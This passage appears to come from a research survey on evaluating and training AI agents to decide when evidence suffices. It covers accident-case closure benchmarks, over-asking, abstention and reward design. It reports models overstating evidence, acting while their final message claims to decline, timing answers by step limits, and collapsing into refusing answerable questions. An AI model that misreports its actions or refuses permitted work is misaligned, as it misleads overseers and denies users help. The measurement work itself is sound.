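In one case, a small plane failed to climb on two takeoffs, reached about 20 feet on the third and hit trees. A later test found low compression in one cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with no training on Nautil, closed the case with the conclusion that the engine had failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the precise mechanical reason for the low compression could not be determined, but still closed the case.

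The main results come from 64 test cases based on official reports, of which 23 should close and 41 should stay open. Bi and colleagues report the server cases separately because their labels are unreliable. The model GPT-6 Sol supplied those labels, but it closed only five of the 39 server cases labeled "closed" when it investigated them under the same rules as the other models.

#### Closing the right cases

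The first test is whether the model closes the right cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of closable cases that the model closes and the percentage of undetermined cases that it leaves open. A model that always closes or never closes gets 50.

A case's source largely predicts its label. Most cases from the transport and chemical safety boards have a known cause, while most from the two US agencies that supplied the aviation and vehicle cases do not. A rule that closes every board case and leaves the others open is right on 18 of the 23 closable cases and 36 of the 41 undetermined ones. Its balanced accuracy is 83.0, although it uses no evidence.

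| | Closable cases closed | Undetermined cases left open | Balanced accuracy | Average within each source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.2% | 18.7% | 49.9 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 58.5% | 79.3 | 77.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78.3% | 85.4% | 81.8 | 73.0 |
| Rule using only the source | 78.3% | 87.8% | 83.0 | 50.0 |

The rule outscores both stronger models. (GPT-6 Sol helped build the dataset, so its results are only a reference point.) Bi and colleagues therefore also calculate balanced accuracy within each source and average the results. The rule treats all cases from one source alike, so it scores exactly 50 on this measure. Gemini scores 77.0, so it can distinguish between some cases from the same source.

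However, that figure is based on very few cases. Only two of the vehicle cases and three of the aviation cases in the test should close, and Gemini closed every closable case. The boards have 18 closable cases and five undetermined ones. Gemini scored 70.0 there, so it left two of the five undetermined cases open. Leaving one more open would have raised that score by 10 points.

#### Removing the grounds

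The second test measures evidence dependence, or how much a model's conclusion changes when its supporting evidence is removed. One vehicle case concerns side air bags that could fail to deploy. The file includes 5,235 warranty claims for replacement parts, a record of a campaign to repair defective connectors, and crash tests with the side air bags disabled. The official finding was that the connectors were at fault. The warranty claims show that many parts needed replacing, but the other two items are needed to show why and what followed.

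Bi and colleagues made two new versions of each closable case. They removed the grounds for the conclusion (here, the repair campaign and the crash tests) from one version and the same number of unrelated items from the other, which served as a matched control. The control is needed because a model might leave a case open simply because the file is shorter. If the model closes the control but leaves the other version open, the missing grounds are the likely reason.

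| | Closed the control | Closed without the grounds | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.8% | 87.0% | −5.8 (−15.9 to +4.3) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 92.8% | −7.2 (−17.4 to 0.0) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 34.8% | −47.8 (−69.6 to −26.1) |

Gemini closed nearly all of the cases even without the grounds, which are the items GPT-6 Sol had cited in its own earlier answers. Qwen3.5-9B closed the air bag case on the warranty claims alone. The number of cases GPT-6 Sol closed dropped much more, which shows that the test can detect a model that follows the evidence. However, the design favors GPT-6 Sol, because another model might have closed the same case on other good evidence.

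The table covers only 23 cases, so the intervals are wide. Information from a removed item may also remain elsewhere in the file. Bi and colleagues looked for such leaks in a larger set of 62 cases that included server faults, and found none in 20. Gemini closed slightly more of those 20 without the grounds than in the control, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The results are good evidence that Gemini's decisions depend less on the grounds than GPT-6 Sol's do, but they don't show how much less.

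#### Judging the conclusion and the gap

A model can also make the right decision but support it poorly. In the third test, GPT-6 Sol judges each answer against the official report. It checks whether the cause is right, whether the answer presents a possibility as established, and whether the model had read evidence that supports its claims. If the model leaves the case open, the judge also checks whether the answer names a specific piece of evidence as missing, whether that evidence is missing, and whether its absence explains why the official investigators couldn't determine the cause.

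Gemini named the right cause in 84% of cases but overstated the evidence in 91% of its answers. It named the right cause without overstating in only 9%. It closed 17 of the 41 undetermined cases, and the judge found that it overstated the evidence in all 17. Qwen3.5-9B named the right cause in 54% of cases, overstated the evidence in 97% of its answers, and named the right cause without overstating in 3%.

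When Gemini left a case open, it scored 0.96 out of 1 for describing the gap, so it can often recognize what is missing. In the plane case, it wrote down the problem but still closed the case, which suggests that asking a model to list its uncertainties will not always change its decision.

The overstatement figures depend heavily on the judge. Bi and colleagues gave the same answers to Claude Sonnet 5, which was much more lenient:

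| | Judge | Right cause | Overstated | Right cause, not overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-6 Sol | 54% | 97% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Sonnet 5 | 47% | 81% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Sol | 84% | 91% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 55% | 42% |

In another comparison, three models judged the same 50 answers, none of which came from Gemini. GPT-6 Sol found overstatement in 70%, Grok 4.7 in 72% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%. Each pair of judges agreed 88% of the time on whether the cause was right. The claim that Gemini usually finds the cause is therefore fairly secure, but the 91% figure partly reflects how strict one judge is. The count of 17 closures doesn't depend on a judge, because each answer states whether the case is closed. However, Gemini investigated each case only once, so another run might give a somewhat different number.

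### Asking and searching for too long

A model that left every Nautil case open would never close one too early, so a test also has to count cases left open too long.

*ClosureBench*, introduced earlier with the passenger list example, does this by keeping the facts the same and changing what a missing entry means. In one scenario, a software service may go live only if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but doesn't mention approval. If the record may be incomplete, the agent should ask for more information. If the instructions describe the record as complete, the agent should refuse to let the service go live. In a third version, the record is complete for some kinds of fact but not others.

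The benchmark measures over-asking as the share of cases in which the model requests more information even though a complete record already justifies a refusal. Llama 4 Scout did this 45.6% of the time and Mistral Small 39.0%. Mistral Medium 3.5 and two DeepSeek V4 models did it between 21% and 23% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick never did, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

Using the same facts in all three versions also shows whether a model is applying a fixed rule. A model that always treated a missing entry as false would answer 70% of the true-or-false questions correctly, but it would never get all three versions right in a scenario where the answer depends on whether the record is complete. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of the questions correctly but got all three versions right in only 77.4% of those scenarios.

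Another part of the benchmark gives the model one complete source and one partial source. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 answered the questions with similar accuracy, at 89.5% and 91.6%. But DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a gap in the partial source as proof 29.7% of the time, though it rarely ignored the complete source. Mistral Medium never treated a gap in the partial source as proof, but it failed to accept a gap in the complete source as proof 28.6% of the time.

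These short, artificial scenarios specify which records are complete, which real databases rarely do. They show that some models have trouble applying the rule, but they don't measure how often agents ask needless questions in real work.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) is closer to ordinary use. It tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. The agents asked 609 questions, of which only 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% were about neither. Some of the repetition was reasonable, since agents often asked for confirmation when a user had wanted to review an action first. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of runs (23.0% and 11.8%). An agent can therefore ask too few questions even when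 many of those it asks are unnecessary.

Searching for too long is a related error. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that answered questions with a search tool the researchers could break. The agents judged 97% to 100% of a broken tool's results useless, yet most kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them at that point. When the researchers made it answer, it was right on 114. The basic instructions didn't mention a limit on searching, so continuing wasn't obviously unreasonable.

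When Zhang and colleagues told agents that they had eight actions, three small models answered more often, but mostly on the last action. When the limit was doubled, these models waited until the sixteenth action and succeeded no more often. With the eight-action limit, their success rate was about the same as, or higher than, that of agents the researchers forced to answer after five useless results in a row. The success rate therefore didn't reveal that the models were timing their answers by the action limit.

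The researchers therefore compared decisions at the same step. They measured how often an agent answered when every result so far had been useless, and how often it answered when the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. An agent that decides only by the number of steps taken will answer equally often in both cases, while one that responds to the run of useless results should answer more often in the first. None of the open models answered more often in the first case when they made their own decisions under the basic instructions. A useful result may also give an agent good reason to answer, which complicates the comparison, but a further analysis that separated the two effects led to a similar finding.

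### Agents that should stop instead of acting

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know when to act and when to abstain, using 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is safe to complete. The other is identical except for one change that would make the result wrong, harmful or unjustified, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two contradictory records. The agent should then refuse or ask for clarification. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0. An agent that decides at random can expect to score at most 25%.

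The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%, though stronger models have appeared since. On average, the 17 models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete but only 59.1% of those they should not. If the two abilities were unrelated, we would expect the models to get about 48% of the pairs right (0.806 × 0.591). They averaged 45.7%, so a model's success at a task is a poor predictor of whether it will notice when to stop.

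The two leading models made different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.5% of the tasks it should complete and held back on 65.4% of those it should not complete. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the share of pairs handled correctly doesn't take that into account.

Some agents recognized the problem too late. For example, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. In 2.6% of the tasks that called for stopping, the agent took the action but the judge classified its reply as declining. Such a run would look like a success to someone who read only the agent's last message, so Liu and colleagues also checked the agent's actions.

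In some tasks, the agent could discover the problem only after it had started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent saw the problem in a tool's output and carried on. More searching would not have helped in these cases, because the agent already had the evidence and didn't act on it, much like Gemini in the plane case.

The test counts refusing and asking as equally good, so it can't show whether an agent would have asked for the right information. It also reveals little about how long an agent takes to stop. An agent that gives up after 50 futile steps may get the same pass as one that stops after two. According to Liu and colleagues, *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) measures this. It adapts existing shopping, command-line and question-answering tests so that some tasks are impossible, then records whether the agent stops and how quickly.

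### One score for both errors

*EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026) gives agents office tasks with missing, redundant or conflicting information, and subtracts the smallest number of facts the agent needed from the number it requested. The result is negative if the agent asks for too few facts and positive if it asks for too many. An agent that asks for two too few in half its tasks and two too many in the other half would average 0, as if it had made no errors, so *EA-Bench* reports the positive and negative differences separately.

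On the easier tasks with imperfect information, 22.7% of the successful results were "ungrounded", meaning the agent had not obtained all the information the result depended on. When one fact was missing, OpenAI's Astra requested 1.0 facts on average, while the other eight models requested between 0.2 and 0.6.

Counting questions still doesn't show how much harm they did. A single needless question may be a minor annoyance, while one missing question may cost a company its database. Both errors can go on the same scale if we measure how much worse an agent does than it could have done:

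excess loss = expected loss of the agent's policy − expected loss of the best available policy

A policy is a rule for what to ask, when to stop and what to do. In the earlier outage example, the database has a 20% probability of being corrupt. If only one check is informative, and every other question adds 1 to the loss and reveals nothing, the best policy is to run that check and follow its result, with an expected loss of 4.08.

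| Policy | Expected loss | Excess loss | From stopping early | From useless questions | From the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the check and follow it | 4.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the check, ask three useless questions, follow the check | 7.08 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Escalate at once | 8.00 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Roll back at once | 10.00 | 5.92 | 3.92 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Run the check, then roll back whatever it finds | 11.00 | 6.92 | 0 | 0 | 6.92 |

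An agent that rolls back immediately skips a check that would have saved 3.92, and rolling back loses 2 more than escalating would have. The agent in the last row gathers the right evidence and stops at the right time, but does worst of all because it ignores the result. It would still get full marks on a test that counted only questions and stopping times.

In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that the part of the loss due to stopping can always be split up in a similar way. Their agent works down a ranked list of tools and decides how many to acquire. At each point, they compare the payoff from stopping with the best payoff from continuing. The agent's total shortfall is the sum of these differences over the points where it made the wrong choice, so each mistake counts in proportion to the payoff it lost.

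Feng and colleagues calculate these differences using information the agent doesn't have about which tools the task required. That is useful for training but would be an unfair measure of judgment. For example, the outage check looks unnecessary in hindsight whenever it points to corruption. The excess loss in the table avoids this problem by comparing the agent with the best policy that uses only the information available at the time.

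The result also depends on the penalty for each question. With a penalty of 1, a fourth useless question would bring the excess loss to 4.00, slightly worse than escalating without checking. With a penalty of 2, three useless questions would add 6.00, slightly worse than rolling back at once. If people disagree about how heavily to weigh an engineer's time, researchers should report the score at several penalties instead of choosing one that favors a particular model.

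Luck can also distort the results. An agent that always rolls back at once loses nothing in 80% of outages and 50 in the rest, so it could easily look good in a short test. Estimating its average loss to within 2 would take nearly 400 outages. If the researchers know the true probabilities, they can avoid most of this noise by scoring each decision on its expected loss, given the evidence the agent had, instead of its actual loss.

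In real investigations nobody knows the best policy. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) describes a limit that can still help, the expected value of perfect information. This is how much knowing the truth would improve the decision on average, and no evidence can be worth more. In the outage, an agent that knew the cause would escalate only when the database was corrupt. It would lose 1.6 on average, compared with 8 for an agent that escalates at once, so perfect information is worth 6.4. An agent that spends more than 6.4 on questions, on average, must do worse than one that escalates at once, however good its questions are.

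### A test that a reader could build

A fairly small test can combine these methods. For the outage agent, testers can write incident files in pairs, where one file contains enough evidence to establish the cause and the other lacks one decisive fact. Sometimes the agent can get that fact by asking, and sometimes nobody has it, so the right response is to hand the case to an engineer. The agent shouldn't be told which kind of file it has. Two experts should agree on the decisive fact before any model sees the files, because hindsight could otherwise affect their judgment.

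The files should come from several companies, and each company should supply equal numbers of settled and unsettled cases. Some rules that ignore the evidence are then worth trying, such as closing cases by company or file length, or always stopping after three questions. If such a rule scores well, the cases need rebalancing. Otherwise, the rule's score should at least appear beside the models' scores, as it does in Nautil.

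The test should assign a stated penalty to each question, wrong rollback and needless escalation. Running it with several different penalties shows whether the agent takes them into account or behaves the same way regardless. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out the best policy for an agent that can either search for a missing fact or ask a busy person. In one example, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty for asking is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

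For each file that the agent closes correctly, testers can make two more copies, one without the facts that settle the cause and one without an equal number of irrelevant facts. The experts should choose which facts to remove, so that the test doesn't favor whichever model wrote the reference answers. Doubling the number of permitted steps in some runs will also reveal agents that wait for the deadline.

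The results should keep three skills apart:

| Skill | What to report |
|---|---|
| Asking | The share of missing decisive facts that the agent requested, and the share of its questions that requested one |
| Stopping | How often it committed before the evidence was sufficient, and how many questions it asked afterward |
| Answering | How often it was right once the evidence was sufficient, and how much more often it closed the control than the file without the grounds |

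*iPrefBench* (2026) applies much the same pair of measures to the questions asked by agents that operate a phone, using a list of facts that only the user can supply. It counts repeated requests separately, so asking the same thing twice lowers an agent's score. *CLEAT* (2026) compares several methods for training or prompting agents to ask questions, and finds that methods with similar rates of asking can differ substantially in how often the decision to ask was right, so the rate of asking is not enough by itself. The excess loss can be reported beside these measures as an overall score.

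With 23 cases, the interval for Gemini's evidence dependence was about 17 points wide. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so about 90 cases would halve it. Running each case several times averages out some of the randomness in a model's answers, but it can't make up for having too few cases.

Finally, the test should use at least two sets of instructions, one that encourages questions and one that discourages them. *Ambig-DS* (2026) did this with data-analysis tasks. Models encouraged to ask often did so on ambiguous tasks, but also on fully specified ones. When discouraged, they asked fewer needless questions, but often chose an interpretation of an ambiguous task without telling the user. If the number of questions a model asks rises or falls on both kinds of task together, the instructions have changed how much it asks without making it better at noticing what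 is missing.

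## Whether training rewards confident answers over inquiry

Instructions can make a model ask more or fewer questions, but its starting tendency comes from training. Developers usually train a language model first to predict text (pretraining), then to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), and finally to earn rewards (reinforcement learning). The rewards may come from people's preferences between replies or from automatic checks of whether an answer is right. If guessing earns more reward than asking a question, the model should learn to guess.

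### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models reward guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer has an expected score of 0.1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, however unsure the model is. If two models know the same things, the one that always guesses will outscore the one that abstains when unsure.

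The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, including SWE-bench, where a software patch either passes its tests or fails. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its criteria than a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

Their remedy is to penalize errors and tell the model the penalty in advance. If *t* is the confidence above which a model should answer, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with confidence *p* then expects

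*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. One that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. Some exams for people, such as India's JEE, also penalize wrong answers.

The arithmetic shows which behavior would earn a model the highest score. It explains how real models behave only if developers train or select them for such scores. Kalai and colleagues think developers do, but they don't test this by training models under different grading schemes. They also show that some errors would arise without any rewards. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

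### When the model can ask

Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for a request for clarification. This is a problem only if the request is the model's final response. If the model receives a reply and can then answer, the same grading can favor asking.

Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer, and asking a question would make it 90% sure. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns none, its expected score is 0.6 if it answers immediately and 0.9 if it asks first. It should therefore ask whenever the penalty for asking is less than 0.3 points. The table adds penalties for wrong answers, assuming the reply always leaves the model 90% sure.

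| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer at once | Best score without asking | Ask, then answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0 (abstain) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | −3.0 | 0 (abstain) | 0 | 0 |

Harsher penalties don't always encourage inquiry. A moderate penalty doubles the value of the question, but a penalty of 9 makes it worthless because even 90% confidence is then not enough to make answering worthwhile.

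So right-or-wrong grading alone can't explain why a model fails to ask. Other features of training must discourage questions. There may be nobody to reply, so the question itself is graded as the answer. In the example, asking would then score 0 and guessing 0.6. With a penalty of 3, even a good question would score only the same as "I don't know". The training data may also contain few conversations in which the assistant asks questions. The reward may include a penalty for each turn, or the people who rate replies may prefer an immediate answer.

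A model may also be bad at using the replies to its questions. In the original MediQ experiments, giving models the option to ask questions made them less accurate. Such a model would score higher by not asking, and reinforcement learning would train it not to ask. It might then continue to avoid questions even after it became able to use the answers.

### Judging a question by what follows

Raters usually see a conversation and rank several possible next replies. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that this favors complete answers based on a guess, because raters never see where a clarifying question would have led.

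Researchers tried an alternative in which the rater answers the model's question, sees its next reply, and judges the result. The raters were simulated users, each with a different acceptable answer in mind. A question about "football", for instance, could refer to either of two sports, and a good clarifying question lets the model give each user the answer they wanted.

The researchers trained three small models and tested them on 1,960 factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and reflect both how many of the expected answers a model found and how many of its answers were right.

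| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, with further training on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, with further training on ratings of the later answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ratings based on the later answer produced clearly better questions. Ratings of single replies helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models. The comparison shows that ratings of single replies are poor at identifying useful questions. Whether they also discourage models from asking remains open, because every model in the last three rows asked a question every time.

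The simulated user also knew the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but the remaining replies may still have included hints. This may partly explain why asking raised Llama 2's score even on unambiguous questions, from 25.4 to 38.3.

Deciding when to ask was harder. When Llama 2 could choose between asking and answering, 53.7% of its choices matched people's judgments of whether the question was ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was somewhat better at recognizing clear questions that it could already answer correctly. Overall, it scored 24.3, below the 32.8 it got when it always asked.

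In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) simulated the next few turns of conversation after each possible reply and rewarded the reply according to how the whole conversation went. The reward combined task success, a penalty for length, and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

One of their examples comes close to what Zhang and colleagues suspected. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately provides code that assumes the user wants everything in lowercase and common words removed. The other asks what the user prefers. A language model that rated each reply's immediate helpfulness preferred the first, although its code was wrong. A check of whether the task was complete gave both replies 0. Once the reward covered two or three later turns, the question scored much higher. An immediate reward can therefore favor an assumption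 over a question, but this is a single example rated by a language model.

After this kind of training on coding tasks, Llama-3.1-8B asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions in a separate reading test, up from 16.3%. It answered 72.3% of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4%. Asking rose by about 37 points on ambiguous questions and 18 points on clear ones, so the model had become better at telling the two apart but also more inclined to ask in general.

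The engagement rating may have directly encouraged questions. It also seems to have mattered that the reward covered later turns, because a reward with the same components worked less well when it covered only the immediate reply. The length penalty didn't stop the model from asking questions, and its conversations about math problems shrank from about 3,400 tokens to 2,400. A length penalty therefore need not discourage questions that save work later.

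Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original. Those who used a third version, which was told to ask questions but not trained to, took longer than those who used the original, and one person complained that it kept asking the same thing. People don't seem to mind useful questions once they have seen the results. But the participants rated conversations of at least eight turns, so the study doesn't show how they would have rated a question on its own.

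### What reasoning training does to abstention

Some tests measure what happens when a model trained on problems with definite answers is given one without. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The benchmark defines abstention broadly, to include asking for the weight, pointing out that it is missing, or saying "I don't know".

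The researchers compared two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. This drop appeared even on mathematics and science questions, which reasoning training emphasizes, and the models often invented the missing information. Letting one of them reason longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but no more likely to abstain, and in some tests less likely.

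The comparison holds the underlying model constant, so it is good evidence that reasoning training reduced abstention in these two cases. It is weaker evidence that rewards caused the reduction, because both models learned their reasoning mainly by imitating examples from another model. All 20 models in the study, including these two, are also old by now.

Tülu 3 shows the effect of rewards more directly, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training increased abstention for most kinds of unanswerable question. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the model was rewarded for definite answers and began giving them even to questions that have none. The timing fits this explanation, but they didn't test it by repeating the stage with a reward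 for abstaining.

Abstention on questions that lacked a key detail, like the one about the dog, instead fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. The researchers think the example conversations contained too few questions of this kind. If so, changing the reward alone might not fix the problem, because the model would first need examples of noticing missing details.

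The models often did detect the issue, and their chains of thought contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can internally recognize, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it isn't. These findings suggest that the failure comes partly from the decision to answer, although a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to how it reached its answer.

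*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) also offers evidence that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to abstain from answering, according to Bi and colleagues, who built the Nautil accident investigations. In the exploration experiments described earlier, training a small model on task success alone made it discover less of its surroundings. Reinforcement learning need not have these effects, because it teaches whatever behavior earns the reward. Several groups have tried rewarding restraint.

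### Teaching a model when it knows enough

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide when a doctor in a simulated conversation had asked enough questions. A model trained only on conversations that stopped at a good moment may learn to stop after a certain number of questions, regardless of what the patient said, because those conversations also tend to be long.

CaRT instead uses pairs of conversations that are almost identical. The researchers built them in four steps:

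1. They simulated conversations for 1,233 diagnostic problems and measured, after each reply, how often a separate model could make the correct diagnosis.
2. They looked for a question and answer that raised this success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and labeled that moment "stop".
3. They replaced that last question with a less useful one, so that the success rate fell below 30%, and labeled the new version "continue".
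4. They had GPT-4o write an explanation of why stopping or continuing was right in each case.

Because the two conversations have the same length, the model can tell them apart only by their content. In three conversations the researchers examined closely, the original model, Qwen2.5-3B, rarely chose to stop at any point. After ordinary fine-tuning, it grew more likely to stop as the conversation went on, whatever had been said. After training on the pairs, it tended to stop just when the decisive answer arrived.

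On the main test, CaRT led to more correct diagnoses than always stopping after a fixed number of questions equal to CaRT's average. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which were not part of its training, while the original and ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse than the fixed rule.

The explanations had mixed effects. When the researchers asked models to judge 102 new conversations of the same paired kind, the original model was right 57% of the time, the one trained on pairs alone 85%, and the one trained on pairs with explanations 66%. But the explanations made the model's behavior steadier throughout a conversation, so which version is better may depend on the task.

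Another model asked the questions throughout, so CaRT teaches a model when to stop asking but not which questions to ask. This model had to learn to stop, which suggests that models don't always lean towards answering. When Liu and colleagues added reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions to stop or continue, conversations became longer. The reward included no penalty for extra questions and was the same for correctly continuing as for correctly stopping.

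### When penalties teach a model to refuse everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model penalized for errors during training can learn to refuse almost everything, including questions it can answer. Such penalties seem like an easy way to apply the argument of Kalai and colleagues, because a rational model would learn to answer when it is confident enough and abstain otherwise.

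Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 20% chance on the rest, and that a correct answer earns 1 point while an error loses 3. Answering gains an average of 0.6 points per question in the first half and loses 2.2 in the second, so the model should answer only the first half. If it answers every question, it loses an average of 0.8 points per question. Training changes the model's general willingness to answer as well as its judgment of individual questions, and the quickest way to stop the losses is to answer fewer questions of both kinds.

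Once the model rarely answers, it has trouble recovering. If it answers with probability *p*, the training signal for that choice is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. Developers often add a penalty to keep a model close to its original behavior, but the penalty's pull shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.8 towards 0, so the training curve seems to show steady improvement.

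Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, with trivia questions. They tracked 500 questions that it usually got right. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering one of them fell from nearly 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. All three training runs had the same result.

A control experiment switched off the reward signal from questions the model usually got wrong and left the rest of the training unchanged. The model kept answering the easy questions. This is unusually clear evidence that losses on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones.

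A larger version with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as quickly and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered on most of the questions it could answer, although this was a single run. The researchers chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses points, and the model's first word determined whether it answered or refused. Collapse may be less likely in ordinary training, where refusals take many forms. Che and colleagues also explain why other projects have used penalties successfully. Those projects set the penalty at 1, and their training questions may have been easy enough that answering everything didn't lose points.

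The training algorithm can also change the penalty. A common method, GRPO, samples several replies to each question and scales each reward by how much the rewards in the group vary. If one reply is a wrong answer and the others are all abstentions, the scaled result is the same whether the wrong answer was penalized 1 point or 9. The penalty then effectively becomes 1, and the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. A developer who set the penalty at 4.5, intending the model to answer only when it is at least 82% sure, would be training it to guess when it is between 50% and 82% sure.

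*Rewards for stated confidence* avoid the collapse. The model has to answer every question during training and also report a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. It receives

1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is a version of the Brier score, and a model maximizes it by reporting its true chance of being right. Abstention comes later, when the developer withholds answers whose confidence is too low.

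If developers use this score alone, a model can earn more by deliberately answering wrongly. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence averages 0.79 points, but it would get 1 for a wrong answer reported with 0% confidence. Developers therefore need to reward correct answers as well. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines the two, and Che and colleagues calculate that the reward for correctness should carry more weight than the confidence score.

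With the combined reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered about 80% of the questions it was likely to know, up from 47%, and became more accurate and better calibrated. The researchers read its confidence from its internal state, so they haven't shown that it could state its confidence equally well in words.

A gentler approach is to give some credit for saying "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. In all of these experiments the model could only answer or abstain, so a model trained this way might learn to admit ignorance without learning that it could ask someone.

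### Training an investigator to leave cases open

The Nautil experiments also require the model to request evidence before it decides. Bi and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on 545 example investigations written by GPT-6 Sol. For the accident and vehicle cases, GPT-6 Sol had seen the official report and its conclusion, so the examples show how to reach a known result. Some end with the cause undetermined. Each example contains a **hypothesis ledger**, a running list that marks every possible cause as open, favored or weakened and cites the evidence for each change.

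The researchers then removed parts of the training or added reinforcement learning. The table shows results on the tests from the previous section. A more negative evidence dependence score means the model's decisions followed the evidence more closely.

| | Closable cases closed | Undetermined cases left open | Balanced accuracy | Evidence dependence, in points | Answers that overstated the evidence |
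|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.2% | 18.7% | 49.9 | −5.8 | 97% |
| Trained on the examples | 44.9% | 93.5% | 69.2 | −26.1 | 35% |
| Same, without the ledger | 62.3% | 90.2% | 76.3 | −8.7 | 39% |
| Same, without undetermined cases | 94.2% | 0.0% | 47.1 | −8.7 | 84% |
| Examples, then reward for the right decision | 81.2% | 85.4% | 83.3 | −15.9 | 38% |
| Examples, then reward for judged quality as well, if the decision was right | 56.5% | 89.4% | 73.0 | −20.3 | 33% |
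| Examples, then reward for judged quality as well, on every run | 17.4% | 95.9% | 56.7 | −15.9 | 19% |

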